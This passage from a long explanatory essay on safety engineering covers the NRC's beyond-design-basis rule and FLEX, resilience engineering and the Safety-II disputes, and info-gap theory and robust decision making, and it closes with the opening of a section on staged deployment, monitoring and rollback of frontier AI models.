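The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) made these orders a general rule, section 50.155 of its regulations. The current wording is in *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. In all three phases and across the whole site, plants must be able to maintain or restore core cooling, the containment's function, and cooling of the used-fuel pools. Staff need a reliable way to read the water level in each pool remotely until five years after any of the fuel in that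 pool was last used in a reactor. Separate guidelines cover explosions or fires that destroy large areas of the plant. Most plants had to comply by September 9, 2021, and those that had also received an order about containment vents had an extra year.

FLEX responds to the state of the plant, so planners don't have to predict how it got there. Its official purpose is to deal with natural events such as earthquakes and floods, but a portable pump would work just as well after a cause nobody had foreseen. Leveson could accept most of this, since the loss of power and cooling is much like one of her hazards. But the strategy is built mainly around that one state. It offers less against an accident in which the plant has power but a faulty control system gives the wrong commands, or in which the pipes are too badly damaged to connect the portable pumps. It also assumes that the installed equipment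 will last until people can reach and connect the portable equipment.

The rule is weakest on protecting the portable equipment itself. Plants must reasonably protect it against natural events as large as those in the plant's design basis, even though it is meant to help after larger ones. For example, a plant designed for a five-meter flood may store its portable pumps where a six-meter flood would ruin them. Plants can choose to store them on higher ground, but a plant that only meets the minimum could lose its ordinary and portable equipment in the same flood.

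There is little evidence yet about how well FLEX would work. No American plant has lost all its alternating-current power and its heat sink together since the order, so nobody has had to use the whole strategy in an emergency. Exercises could provide some evidence, and the rule the NRC proposed in 2015 included a paragraph on drills and exercises. The commissioners approved the final rule by three votes to two in January 2019, according to POWER's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. The current text requires plants to train the people who would carry out the strategies but does not require drills. Plants can test their pumps and practice connecting them, which shows that the equipment is ready for the emergency they have assumed but is weaker evidence that tired people could do the same work in the dark on a damaged site.

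### A proposal to rely more on frequency estimates

The NRC is reconsidering how much its rules should depend on estimates of how likely accidents are. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a revision of its licensing rules. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC wants safety assessments to focus on "credible, realistic risks", and it would match emergency planning and the choice of sites more closely to each reactor's risk. Plants would still need to provide reasonable assurance that the authorities could protect people in an emergency. In the NRC's announcement, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the new rule would remove "rigid frameworks" and unnecessary conservatism. Nieh expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

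Smaller evacuation zones for very small reactors fit easily with defense in depth. These reactors contain less radioactive material and may need a smaller zone even in the worst case, so planners can reduce the zone without relying on estimates of how often accidents happen. In the slides for the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the staff propose using the frequency of the initiating event to decide which accidents belong in the design basis, which is harder to reconcile with defense in depth. Rarer events would still receive attention, but plants could also use less stringently regulated equipment to handle them. After Three Mile Island, the NRC's task force found that experts had known many of the events were possible but had judged them too improbable to include in the design basis. If analysts make the same mistake under a frequency threshold,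 a plant would again face an accident that its most stringently regulated equipment was not designed to handle.

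## Resilience engineering and the capacity to adapt

Portable pumps can help in accidents nobody foresaw, but only because someone decided beforehand that a plant might need pumps. Resilience engineers put more weight on people's ability to work out a response when the plan doesn't fit. The general argument for this is older than their field. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do harm, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them.

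Wildavsky recommends anticipation when people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it, and he accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He prefers resilience when the danger is hard to predict or nobody knows a good remedy, which he thinks is more common. Measles vaccination suits anticipation because doctors know the disease and the vaccine works. A country can prepare for a disease that doesn't exist yet only by building up general resources such as trained doctors, laboratories and money.

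Cost is central to the argument because money spent on a danger that never arrives isn't available for one that does. In an encyclopedia entry on Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky note that people in rich countries are healthier and live longer than people in poor ones, which suggests that wealth protects against dangers nobody has identified. Aaron Wildavsky also drew on the ecologist C. S. Holling, in a passage quoted in Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*. Holling found that populations in stable climates were less able to absorb chance extremes than populations used to harsh, changeable ones. Neither observation shows that a hospital or a reactor would be safer with fewer precautions. Rich countries also spend more on precautions, and a wild population can recover after most of its members die, which nobody would accept as a way for a hospital to learn.

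### Systems that change faster than people can describe them

Resilience engineering became a distinct field in the 2000s. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson edited one of its founding books in 2006, although Leveson has since severely criticized the direction Hollnagel took.

Hollnagel (2008), in *From protection to resilience*, starts from what he calls safety by design, which means taking every practicable precaution in advance. This works for systems he calls tractable. Analysts must know the principles on which such a system works and be able to describe it fairly quickly and without too many details, and the system must not change while they are describing it. A water pump meets these conditions, but a hospital emergency department doesn't, because its staff, equipment and patients will have changed before anyone finishes the description.

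If the description is incomplete, the procedures based on it will be too, and staff will have to adjust what they do when they meet situations that the procedures don't fit. Verhagen, De Vos and colleagues (2022), in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, explain how this happens in an emergency department, where the written workflow assumes enough capacity for the patients who arrive. When there isn't enough, doctors order tests early, switch between patients while they wait for results, decide who can safely wait, and find extra space. Hollnagel concludes that managers can't make such a system safe by eliminating variation in how people work, because that variation keeps it running. Safety by design therefore needs what he calls safety by management, in which people watch how the work is going and step in when the variation threatens to get out of control.

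Incomplete procedures are a good reason to add a capacity to adapt, but not to do without a hazard list. The list can include "a patient receives the wrong drug" even when nobody can foresee every way it might happen.

The healthcare white paper *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) gave the two approaches their best-known names. Under Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, and managers look for failures and fix them. Under Safety-II, it means that as many things as possible go right, and managers try to understand and support the adjustments that make everyday work succeed. If an operation fails once in 10,000 times, almost all the reports, databases and investigations are about that failure rather than the 9,999 successes. Hollnagel and colleagues think the same adjustments produce both successes and failures, so studying only the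 failures gives a distorted picture of the work.

### Four abilities and a reserve

Hollnagel defines a resilient organization as one whose people can respond to what is happening, monitor what could soon become critical, anticipate what may happen later, and learn from what has already happened. Verhagen and colleagues illustrate these four abilities with a hospital in the COVID-19 pandemic. Managers monitored the numbers of infected patients and sick staff. They responded by changing schedules and moving non-urgent services out of the hospital. They forecast how a rise in infections would affect capacity, and after each wave they reviewed what had worked and why.

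Hollnagel says that real situations often don't match the expected ones, so staff have to adapt the prepared response to current needs and resources. He also wants people to reconsider from time to time what they monitor, because otherwise they will keep monitoring things that may no longer matter.

Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, has concentrated on what happens when even this isn't enough. People, teams and organizations can all handle a limited range of demands. Woods calls using up that range saturation, and he calls the ability to stretch it when a surprise pushes them to its edge graceful extensibility. In graceful degradation, by contrast, a system under stress loses function step by step. A hospital degrades gracefully if it cancels routine operations in a crisis, and extends its capacity if it brings in nurses from a neighboring hospital.

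Woods derives the theory from the assumptions that resources are always finite and change never stops. Every unit will therefore run out of capacity at some point and need help from others. Surfing Complexity's *Plus c'est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021) explains that Woods wants to know why some systems adapt repeatedly while others adapt once and collapse at the next change.

A fire commander who waits until reinforcements are certain to be needed has waited too long. If reinforcements take 20 minutes to arrive and the fire ties up another crew every 10 minutes, the commander has to call for help while two crews are still free, when the call may look unnecessary. For the same reason, commanders try to keep some crews in reserve. The reserve is a generic defense because it is as useful for a collapsing roof as for a second fire next door.

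United Airlines Flight 232 is a well-known case of people adapting to an event nobody had planned for. In July 1989, the tail engine of the DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the fragments disabled all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. The crew had no procedure for this because the designers had considered the loss of all three systems practically impossible. The pilots found that they could steer roughly by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. An off-duty instructor traveling as a passenger came to the cockpit and worked the throttles. The aircraft crashed on landing at Sioux City, Iowa, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

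The crew's skill saved many lives, although 112 people died. It would be hard to base a safety argument on that skill, because nobody had arranged for a spare instructor to be on board and two engines happened to still be working. The accident shows that people can sometimes cope with an event nobody planned for, but not how often they will.

### Adaptation as a claim in a safety case

"Our staff are resilient" would be a poor claim in a safety case, because reviewers wouldn't know what to check. An engineer could make it more useful by naming a function, a load and a period. For example, a hospital might claim that it can keep enough trained nurses at every intensive-care bed for two weeks if admissions rise 50% above plan. The claim covers an epidemic, a train crash and the closure of a neighboring hospital without listing any of them, but it covers only surprises that bring extra patients.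 It doesn't cover a software fault that corrupts prescriptions unnoticed, because staff can't adapt to a problem they don't know about.

A broader claim would cover more surprises but be harder to test. This is one reason for the criticism, discussed later, that such arguments can't be shown wrong. Reviewers can check the narrower claim by asking how many nurses are free at the busiest hour, how long extra staff would take to arrive, and whether other hospitals have agreed to help. Staff at a nuclear plant do much the same when they count the working ways to cool a core.

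Hollnagel devised the Resilience Analysis Grid, also called the Resilience Assessment Grid, to assess the four abilities. It consists of questions about each ability, and people who know the organization rate the answers. Repeating the exercise can show whether an ability seems to be getting stronger or weaker. The ratings are opinions, though, and staff who have never faced a serious surprise may misjudge how they would cope with one. To use a high rating as evidence of safety, an engineer would also have to know that highly rated organizations do better when something unexpected happens.

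Verhagen and colleagues suggest borrowing from workplace education, where assessors judge competence from a portfolio of someone's work. An organization could document how it handled difficult situations and reflect on the record with the people involved. This would give reviewers more concrete evidence than a rating, but only about the kinds of situation that had already occurred.

Simulation lets people practice for situations that haven't occurred. *Resilient health care performance in the real world* (2024) describes how Deutsch and colleagues helped prepare a new children's hospital in the United States before it opened. The team looked for hidden threats to safety in the staffing and facilities, then simulated situations the staff were likely to meet. The aims included building the staff's capacity to adapt. A good performance would still be stronger evidence about likely events than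 about surprises, since the designers of an exercise can include only what they have thought of.

### What trials and reviews have found

Most of the studies are from healthcare, and the newest trial found no clear benefit. *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture* (Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial, in a recovery unit for surgical patients at a Norwegian university hospital. In November 2022 the unit introduced Learning from Excellence, a program in which staff report a colleague's good work. The colleague receives the report as a text message, and a team picks some reports to discuss and learn from.

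The researchers compared work engagement, teamwork, working conditions and safety climate in the hospital's last two annual March staff surveys before the program and the first two after it. The comparison group was an intensive care unit without the program at the same hospital. There were 255 responses from the recovery unit and 394 from the comparison unit. The changes in the recovery unit, relative to the comparison unit, were small and not statistically significant. Three were positive, and the change in safety climate was negative.

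The result is weaker evidence against the program than the title suggests. For teamwork, the data are compatible with anything from a 14 percent fall in the odds of a positive answer to a doubling of those odds. There was also little room for improvement, because the study's estimates imply that between 81 and 90 percent of answers in the recovery unit were already positive. The comparison unit had more staff by the end of the study, and the survey had no questions about learning from success. Most importantly for a safety argument, the researchers didn't measure harm to patients.

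The trial also tested only a small part of resilience engineering, since recognizing good work doesn't give a unit spare nurses or the authority to change its schedule. Nurses in earlier interviews also worried that colleagues who never received a report would feel unappreciated, which is partly why the unit stopped reading reports aloud before each shift.

A wider search found many tools but little evidence about patients. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) searched eight databases in 2023, screened 5,298 records and included 22 articles describing 16 tools. Five of the articles contained no empirical study, and most of the others relied on surveys and interviews with staff, who generally liked the tools. The review left out several related methods, including Hollnagel's technique for mapping how variations in everyday work combine,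 because other reviews had covered them.

The few objective results are encouraging but hard to interpret. In one British children's intensive care unit, staff received positive feedback for excellent antibiotic prescribing, and antibiotic use fell by 6.5 percent. This is a real change in care, but the staff earned the feedback by meeting a standard, so the result is weak evidence of an ability to adapt when no standard applies. A British acute medical unit studied cases in which patients had been saved, and reported that its rate of cardiac arrests more than halved. The review gives the earlier rate as 4.3 per 100 and the later one as 1.1 per 1,000, which would be a fall of 97 percent, so one of the denominators is probably wrong. In a Swedish unit for newborns, short daily talks about what had gone well made no difference to most measures of safety culture.

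Older reviews of the wider field had similar results. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, says that a 2018 review of 472 works on resilience engineering reported none that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. A 2017 review of 46 works on safety management found no quantitative studies of whether the approach was useful. Verhagen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Safety-II, also say that tested interventions seem scarce, and that researchers often have difficulty showing that their studies improved the work they described.

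Verhagen and colleagues look for indirect support in established safety programs. For example, hospitals have tried to save more patients who develop a severe complication after surgery by scoring vital signs, so that staff notice a decline early, and by sending a special emergency team. The team is close to a generic defense because staff can call it before anyone knows whether the cause is bleeding, infection or something else. But a hospital can run the program equally well as a barrier against a known hazard, a patient getting worse unnoticed. Its success would therefore support generic defenses more than Safety-II specifically.

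### The disputes with Leveson and Cooper

Leveson's *Safety-III* makes three main objections to Safety-II. The most basic is that Hollnagel never defines "goes right". A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while releasing poison, so harm may increase even as more things go right. If "goes right" means that no accident happens, then "more things go right" means the same as "fewer things go wrong", and Safety-II adds nothing new.

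One answer is to include harm in the definition. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) defines safety as a system's ability to serve its purpose "whilst preventing harm to persons". The paper predates Cooper's critique, but its definition removes the problem of the chemical plant. Including harm also means accepting much of Leveson's point, because someone must decide what counts as harm before applying the definition, and Leveson's method begins with the same decision.

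Leveson also objects that Safety-I is a caricature, because hospitals don't wait for an outbreak before they sterilize instruments, and engineers have tried to anticipate accidents for at least a century. The objection is largely fair. Hollnagel's 2008 paper sets up an idealized "Theory W", in which designers can foresee every contingency, and neither Leveson nor Rushby believes that. However, the related complaint about overemphasis on compliance has some support. Provan and colleagues cite a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries, whose common tasks included checking compliance, writing procedures and investigating accidents. They also assessed risks, so their work was not purely reactive, but much of it resembles what Hollnagel criticizes.

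The most serious objection for a safety case is that success breeds overconfidence. Leveson argues that when no accident happens, the risk may be unchanged and only people's opinion of it different. Suppose nurses use a shortcut that raises the chance of serious harm from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. They would still have about a 61 percent chance of using it 500 times without serious harm, compared with 95 percent for the proper method. Staff who studied those 500 successes would probably see the shortcut as a clever adaptation that saves time.

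Hollnagel partly guards against complacency. He says people in a resilient organization keep "a constant sense of unease", and the white paper recommends staying alert to the possibility of failure. Neither helps a nurse tell a safe shortcut from a lucky one. Provan and colleagues' better answer is to watch for signs that safety margins are shrinking. If a ward gets through one busy night with one nurse free and the next with none, both nights went right, but the margin has gone. Leveson's objection is therefore strong against counting successes but much weaker against measuring how close each success came to failing.

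Cooper points out that 5,333 of about 125 million American workers died from injuries at work in 2019, and that 125,000 would have died if work had gone right for 99.9 percent of them. A very high rate of success can therefore hide many deaths. Hollnagel and colleagues don't suggest being satisfied with such a rate, but a safety case still can't use a high proportion of successes as its evidence. Whether a dangerous system is acceptable depends on how often rare failures happen, which is hard to see from the proportion.

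Cooper also argues that giving workers control of safety decisions could be dangerous, and cites deep-sea fishing, where skippers who make all the decisions keep working in worsening weather, while formal safety structures have halved the rate of fatal accidents. This is a serious objection to the most radical proposals in the field, such as the call for "Safety Anarchists" by Sidney Dekker, a leading advocate of the new approach. It is less effective against guided adaptability, the position Dekker later took with Provan and Woods, in which managers support people who have to depart from the plan and are ready to give up production when safety margins shrink. The skippers in Cooper's example have no such support when they are under pressure to fill the hold.

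On the evidence, Cooper's main criticism stands, although Cooper works for a safety consultancy and favors behavior-based safety, and so isn't a neutral judge. Provan and colleagues reply in effect that the established approach has gaps too, because there is no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve their organizations' results. Even if that is right, weak evidence for the established approach isn't evidence for Safety-II. Verhagen and colleagues think it seems paradoxical to judge Safety-II by counting accidents, as Safety-I does. But if staff who adapt well protect their patients, fewer patients should be harmed, and researchers can count harmed patients whichever theory they prefer.

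Advocates of adaptation don't want it to replace established safety work. Hollnagel and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. Provan and colleagues write that guided adaptability builds on centralized control, including hazard analysis. A hospital that followed their advice would keep its infection rules and drug dose checks, and would also keep some nurses free to respond when the rules don't fit.

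## Choosing defenses when probabilities are unknown

A hospital that employs extra nurses to handle unforeseen dangers has less money for precautions against the dangers it knows about. If managers knew how likely each danger was, they could compare the expected losses, but they have no probabilities for dangers they haven't identified. Choosing without such probabilities is called decision-making under deep uncertainty. Climate policy is a standard example, because researchers dispute whether anyone can responsibly assign probabilities to different amounts of warming.

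Info-gap theory and robust decision making are two methods for choosing defenses when probabilities are unknown. Either can justify paying for a generic defense without assigning a probability to the unknown hazards, as a small example shows.

### A specific guard or a generic containment

Suppose the listed hazards of a plant will cost 100 over its lifetime, in some unit of loss, and hazards that nobody has listed will cost an estimated 20. The operator can afford one defense. Option A is a specific guard that cuts the listed loss from 100 to 10 and does nothing about the rest. Option B is a generic containment that cuts every loss by 60 percent. If u is the unlisted loss, the totals are

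A: 10 + u

B: 40 + 0.4u

If u is 20, as estimated, A costs 30 and B costs 48, so an operator who trusts the estimate should choose A. The two cost the same when u is 50, and B costs less above that. But the estimate is little more than a guess, so the operator needs a way to account for its unreliability.

The example assumes that the operator can afford only one defense. If the operator could afford both and they worked independently, the total would be 4 + 0.4u, which is lower than with either defense alone for any value of u.

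### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion, developed info-gap theory from work on the reliability of mechanical structures. An info-gap is the difference between what people know and what they need to know to decide responsibly. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), Ben-Haim asks how wrong a model can be with the outcome still acceptable.

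The analyst starts with an estimate, ũ, of the unknown quantity. Around it the analyst draws a family of sets, U(h, ũ), where h is the size of the possible error. When h is zero, the set contains only the estimate, and every larger set contains all the smaller ones. The analyst doesn't claim to know how large the error really is. The analyst also needs a requirement, which is the worst result that people can accept. The robustness of an option is the largest error at which it still meets the requirement for every value in the set:

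ĥ(q) = max { h ≥ 0 : L(q, u) ≤ L_c for every u in U(h, ũ) }

Here q is the option, L(q, u) is the loss it leads to, and L_c is the largest tolerable loss.

Ben-Haim applies this to a loaded beam in lecture notes from the Technion (2020). Suppose a four-meter beam rests on supports at its ends and fails if the bending moment exceeds 20 kilonewton-meters. Engineers expect an even load of 6 kilonewtons per meter. An even load of w on a beam of length L produces a maximum bending moment of wL²/8, so this beam can carry up to 10 kilonewtons per meter. Its robustness is therefore 4 kilonewtons per meter, the difference between 10 and the expected 6. The beam will survive any uneven load that stays within 4 kilonewtons per meter of the estimate at every point, so the engineers don't have to predict how the load will be distributed within that range.

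In the plant example, suppose the largest tolerable total is 80. Option A meets the requirement as long as u is no more than 70, and B as long as u is no more than 100. The estimate of u is 20, so A has a robustness of 50 and B a robustness of 80. An operator who wants to be safe against a bad estimate should choose B, although B is worse if the estimate is right.

The answer depends on how much loss the operator can tolerate.

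| Largest tolerable total | Largest unlisted loss A can withstand | Largest unlisted loss B can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 25 |
| 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 70 | 100 |
| 100 | 90 | 150 |

The preference reverses at 60. Below that, the containment lets through so much of the listed loss that it leaves little room for surprises. Ben-Haim's Technion slides (2017) show a similar reversal in choosing between a new technology and an established one, judged by how long a system takes to recover. The new technology is preferable if recovery must be quick, and the established one, whose performance is less uncertain, is preferable if people can wait longer.

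An option that only just meets the requirement when the estimate is right has no robustness. With a limit of 30, for instance, A fails if the unlisted loss is even slightly above 20. Ben-Haim therefore criticizes the habit of choosing the option with the best predicted result, and recommends deciding what result is good enough and choosing the option that can still achieve it despite the largest error in the estimate. In a 2025 abstract from the Technion, Ben-Haim also connects robustness against surprise with resilience, redundancy and flexibility, which generic defenses are supposed to provide.

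With a limit of 80, B is the better choice even without info-gap theory, because it can withstand any unlisted loss that A can. Whatever the true probabilities are, B is therefore at least as likely as A to keep the total within the limit. Ben-Haim calls robustness a proxy for the probability of success in such cases, and has proved that this holds under certain conditions. The operator can use robustness to tell which option is more likely to succeed, but not how likely that is, so B's chance of success might still be poor.

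Ben-Haim also points to evidence that robust strategies are common in animal foraging and financial markets, where competition weeds out those who make bad choices. This is weak support for using the method on rare accidents, because an animal makes thousands of small choices, while a plant operator may never find out whether the containment was a good one.

The operator still has to decide how much robustness is enough, and Ben-Haim accepts that this is a judgment. An option that can withstand five times the estimated loss is not safe if the real loss could be a thousand times the estimate. The choice of tolerable total is just as important, because an operator who already prefers the cheaper defense could pick a total that favors it. A safety case that uses this method should therefore have someone else, such as a regulator, set the total before anyone calculates the robustness.

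### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, developed robust decision making for plans that must last for decades. *Shaping the next one hundred years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) treats long-term policy as a problem of choosing well now instead of predicting the future, and uses sustainable development as its main example.

The analysts begin with a proposed plan and a computer model of the situation. They run the model many times, varying everything they are unsure of, to produce many possible futures. They then look for the conditions that best separate the futures in which the plan meets its goals from those in which it fails. If those conditions are worrying, they revise the plan and run it through the futures again. A revised plan often includes a sign to watch for and an action to take if it appears. Lempert, Popper and colleagues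 (2013) explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that this method replaces the usual practice of designing a plan around one best estimate of the future.

In the plant example, the analysts might vary both the unlisted loss and the share of it that gets through the containment, which option B puts at 40 percent. With a limit of 80, B fails whenever the share multiplied by the unlisted loss exceeds 40, for instance if more than half gets through and the unlisted loss is above 80. The operator could then improve the plan by testing the containment more thoroughly, or by installing the guard now and adding the containment if early unlisted losses are higher than expected. Waiting is sensible if the losses arrive gradually, but useless if the first unlisted loss is catastrophic.

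Analysts often compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future.

| Unlisted loss | Total with A | Total with B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| 20 | 30 | 48 | 0 | 18 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 110 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| 200 | 210 | 120 | 90 | 0 |

The best argument for B, the generic defense in the example, is that its regret never exceeds 30, however small the unlisted loss turns out to be, while A's regret keeps growing with the unlisted loss. But the comparison depends on which futures the analysts include. If the largest unlisted loss they consider is 60, A's largest regret is only 6, and A looks better. B has the smaller maximum regret only if they include unlisted losses above 100.

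Counting successful futures has the same difficulty. With a limit of 80, A succeeds in 70 percent of futures if the analysts spread the unlisted losses evenly between 0 and 100, but in 35 percent if they spread them between 0 and 200. Neither figure is the probability that A will work, since the analysts chose the range. The method is more useful for finding the conditions that would make a plan fail, because those don't change when the analysts add more futures of the same kind. The analysts can then ask experts, or the people at risk, whether the conditions are plausible enough to justify protecting against them.

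### Sniedovich's objections to info-gap theory

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has criticized info-gap theory for two decades. One objection in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) is that the theory isn't new, because it is a form of maximin, a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945. Maximin picks the option whose worst possible result is best. Sniedovich imagines four envelopes, of which a person may open one. One contains either 201 or 202 dollars, and another might contain anything from 2 dollars to 500 million. Maximin favors the envelope with at least 201 dollars, because each of the others could contain less.

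Sniedovich proves the connection by treating the choice as a game against nature. The player picks an option and names an error size, h. Nature then picks the worst value within that error. The player scores h if the option still meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't. In the plant example with a limit of 80, a player who chose B could name 80 and score 80, but would score zero by naming 81. The best score a player can guarantee equals the info-gap robustness of the best option, so the info-gap calculation is a maximin calculation.

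Ben-Haim had described the theory as radically different from all others, and Sniedovich's proof undermines that description. In answers to frequently asked questions, Ben-Haim (2010) accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap decision as a maximin decision by choosing a suitable error size, but replies that people using the two methods can make different choices. Suppose the operator believes that the unlisted loss could be as high as 60. The worst total is then 70 for A and 64 for B, so an operator who applied maximin to the losses would choose B. If the largest tolerable total is 50, neither option can guarantee it, but A meets the limit for unlisted losses up to 40 and B only up to 25, so an operator using info-gap theory would choose A. Maximin also requires the operator to say how bad things could get, which info-gap theory doesn't.

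Sniedovich and Ben-Haim are both right, because Sniedovich applies maximin to the size of the error and Ben-Haim applies it to the size of the loss. Someone choosing a defense has little reason to care whether the method is new.

The other, more serious objection is Sniedovich's argument that info-gap theory examines only possibilities near an estimate that its own users admit is poor. The sets grow outward from the estimate until the option fails, and possibilities beyond that point don't affect the answer. Sniedovich proves that the result doesn't depend on the size of the full range of possibilities, as long as that range extends at least slightly past the point of failure.

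For example, an investor divides a fixed sum between two assets whose future values are unknown, and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated values are 16 and 14, info-gap theory recommends putting 60 percent into the first asset, which can withstand an error of about 7.2 in the estimates. If the estimates are 20 and 20, it recommends an equal split, which can withstand an error of about 14.1. When the estimates are guesses, the investor has no reason to prefer one recommendation to the other. Sniedovich concludes that info-gap theory faces a dilemma, because the uncertainty isn't severe if the estimate is good, and there is no reason to search around the estimate if it is poor.

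Ben-Haim replies that the sets usually have no upper limit, so the analysis isn't confined to any neighborhood, and that nobody has to assume the estimate is correct. If an option can withstand a very large error, people can be confident in it over a wide range, and if it can't, they have been warned. *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022) repeats the objection and compares info-gap robustness to the radius of stability, which engineers and mathematicians have used since the 1960s to study small disturbances. An option can be very robust near the estimate and fragile elsewhere, so Sniedovich wants analysts to examine the whole range of possibilities, or a good sample of it. Robust decision making comes closer to this because its analysts deliberately spread their simulations widely, although they too have to decide where to stop.

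The objection matters little in the plant example with its limit of 80, because B can withstand every unlisted loss that A can. The ranking would be the same if the estimate were 5 or 60. The objection matters much more when there are several unknowns. Suppose the operator is unsure of both the unlisted loss, estimated at 20, and the share that gets through the containment, estimated at 40 percent. If both estimates could be too low by the same proportion, B can withstand both being about 2.2 times their estimates. A doesn't depend on the containment and can withstand an unlisted loss 3.5 times the estimate, so A is more robust. If the error in the share grows only a tenth as fast as the error in the loss, B can withstand an unlisted loss about 3.9 times the estimate and is more robust again. The operator has no evidence about which error would grow faster, so Ben-Haim's reply doesn't settle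 the choice, and large robustness is reassuring only if the analyst has drawn the sets sensibly.

### Comparisons and uses

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) used both robust decision making and info-gap to evaluate possible paths for greenhouse gas emissions when warming might trigger an abrupt change in the climate. Both methods represent uncertainty as sets of plausible futures and look for strategies that do acceptably across them. They led to similar but not identical recommendations. The comparison was not wholly neutral, because Lempert helped to create robust decision making and Ben-Haim, who created info-gap, was not a coauthor. Agreement between the methods also wouldn't show that either was right, because both used the same kind of climate model and would share its omissions.

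McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, used one climate model to compare maximizing the expected benefit with rules that give more weight to the worst cases. The cautious rules favored spending more on cutting emissions in the near term. This resembles the plant example, in which the operator's rule can matter as much as the facts.

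Outside climate policy, the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* lists applications in engineering design, safety analysis, conservation, medicine and finance. These applications show that people find the method usable. Showing that it leads to better decisions would require a record of how those decisions turned out, which would be hard to collect for rare events.

### Hazards missing from the model

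Both methods deal well with a factor whose size is unknown, but a hazard that nobody has thought of is harder to handle because it isn't in the model. For example, most forecasts for the Channel Tunnel, which opened in 1994, left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by ferry operators. Twenty years later, the tunnel still hadn't carried the predicted number of passengers. Varying the factors in those forecasts thousands of times would not have produced a scenario with low-cost airlines.

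The beam is a more encouraging case because its robustness covers loads of any shape within the band, including arrangements no engineer pictured. Ben-Haim's sets can contain whole functions as well as single numbers, so they can cover unforeseen cases of a familiar kind without listing them. But a beam that can withstand an extra 4 kilonewtons per meter may still fail in a fire, which isn't a load.

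Robust decision making also only partly addresses unknown hazards. Analysts can try several different models and discover dangerous combinations of factors that nobody had considered together. In Rushby's example, a list includes every individual hazard but misses two of them occurring at once. A large set of simulations could fill that kind of gap, but it wouldn't reveal a hazard that all the models leave out.

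Ben-Haim acknowledges that no model can describe all future behavior, because people's behavior depends on what they know and nobody can know today what someone will discover tomorrow. Ben-Haim's 2022 Technion slides describe uncertainty as "barely manageable" when even the possible events are unknown.

The plant example avoids the problem only if the operator can measure all the losses in the same unit, because it puts every unlisted hazard into the single number u, much as Kaplan and Garrick put them into one extra category. A kind of harm that nobody thought to count, such as a leak of patient records in an analysis of injuries, would be missing from u however large u was. The formula for B also leaves out any harm the containment might cause, such as trapping people inside.

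The formula's most important assumption is that the containment will stop 60 percent of losses from hazards that nobody has identified. The operator may have good evidence of how it performs against the listed hazards, but the unlisted ones could be different. With a limit of 80, A can withstand an unlisted loss of 70. B can match that only if the containment stops at least 43 percent of the unlisted loss. If it stops 30 percent, B fails once the unlisted loss passes 57, so A, the specific guard, is more robust. The operator can therefore justify the generic defense without knowing how likely the unlisted hazards are, but needs some reason to believe that it would work against them.

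## Staged deployment, monitoring and rollback of frontier AI models

Companies that run online services release each change to a few users and watch what happens, to learn how well their defenses handle unforeseen faults. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, have adopted the same practice. They especially need it because people may use one model to write software, ask about an illness and book a flight, so nobody can list in advance everything that could go wrong.

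The argument that such a release is acceptably safe has five steps:

1. The developer tests the model, mainly for dangers that it already knows about, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
2. It releases the model to a small group, such as vetted businesses or a small share of its users.
3. It monitors how people use the model and how the model behaves.
4. It responds to problems by strengthening safeguards, blocking users or removing features.
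5. It widens access if the problems are manageable, and otherwise withdraws the model and restores an earlier one.

Only the testing before release depends heavily on a list of hazards. Staged deployment and monitoring should also catch problems the tests missed, provided that the small group of first users runs into the same problems as everyone else would, and that somebody notices them before they do unacceptable harm.

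### From canary releases to deployment corrections

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run online services, describes how to test a new version on a small part of the traffic, which is called a canary release. The engineers compare the results with those from the rest of the traffic and roll back if the new version does clearly worse. If a fault makes 20 percent of the new version's requests fail, but only 5 percent of the traffic goes to that version, the overall failure rate is 1 percent. The engineers don't have to foresee the fault, as long as it shows up as failed requests.

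Operators have to choose what to measure. Google recommends a dozen measures at most, because operators tend to ignore or switch off a check that raises too many false alarms. A canary that measures only errors and delays would pass a version that quickly returns wrong answers. The canary also has to run under normal use, since a fault that appears only under heavy load won't show up at a quiet hour.

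Engineers can often limit the damage from a failure before they understand its cause. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) uses its title as a term for actions that help with many kinds of outage. The most common is rollback. Others include moving traffic away from a failing data center, blocking a user whose requests cause crashes, and keeping a reduced service running. Applying a generic mitigation before investigating ends the harm to users sooner and gives engineers as long as they need to find the right fix.

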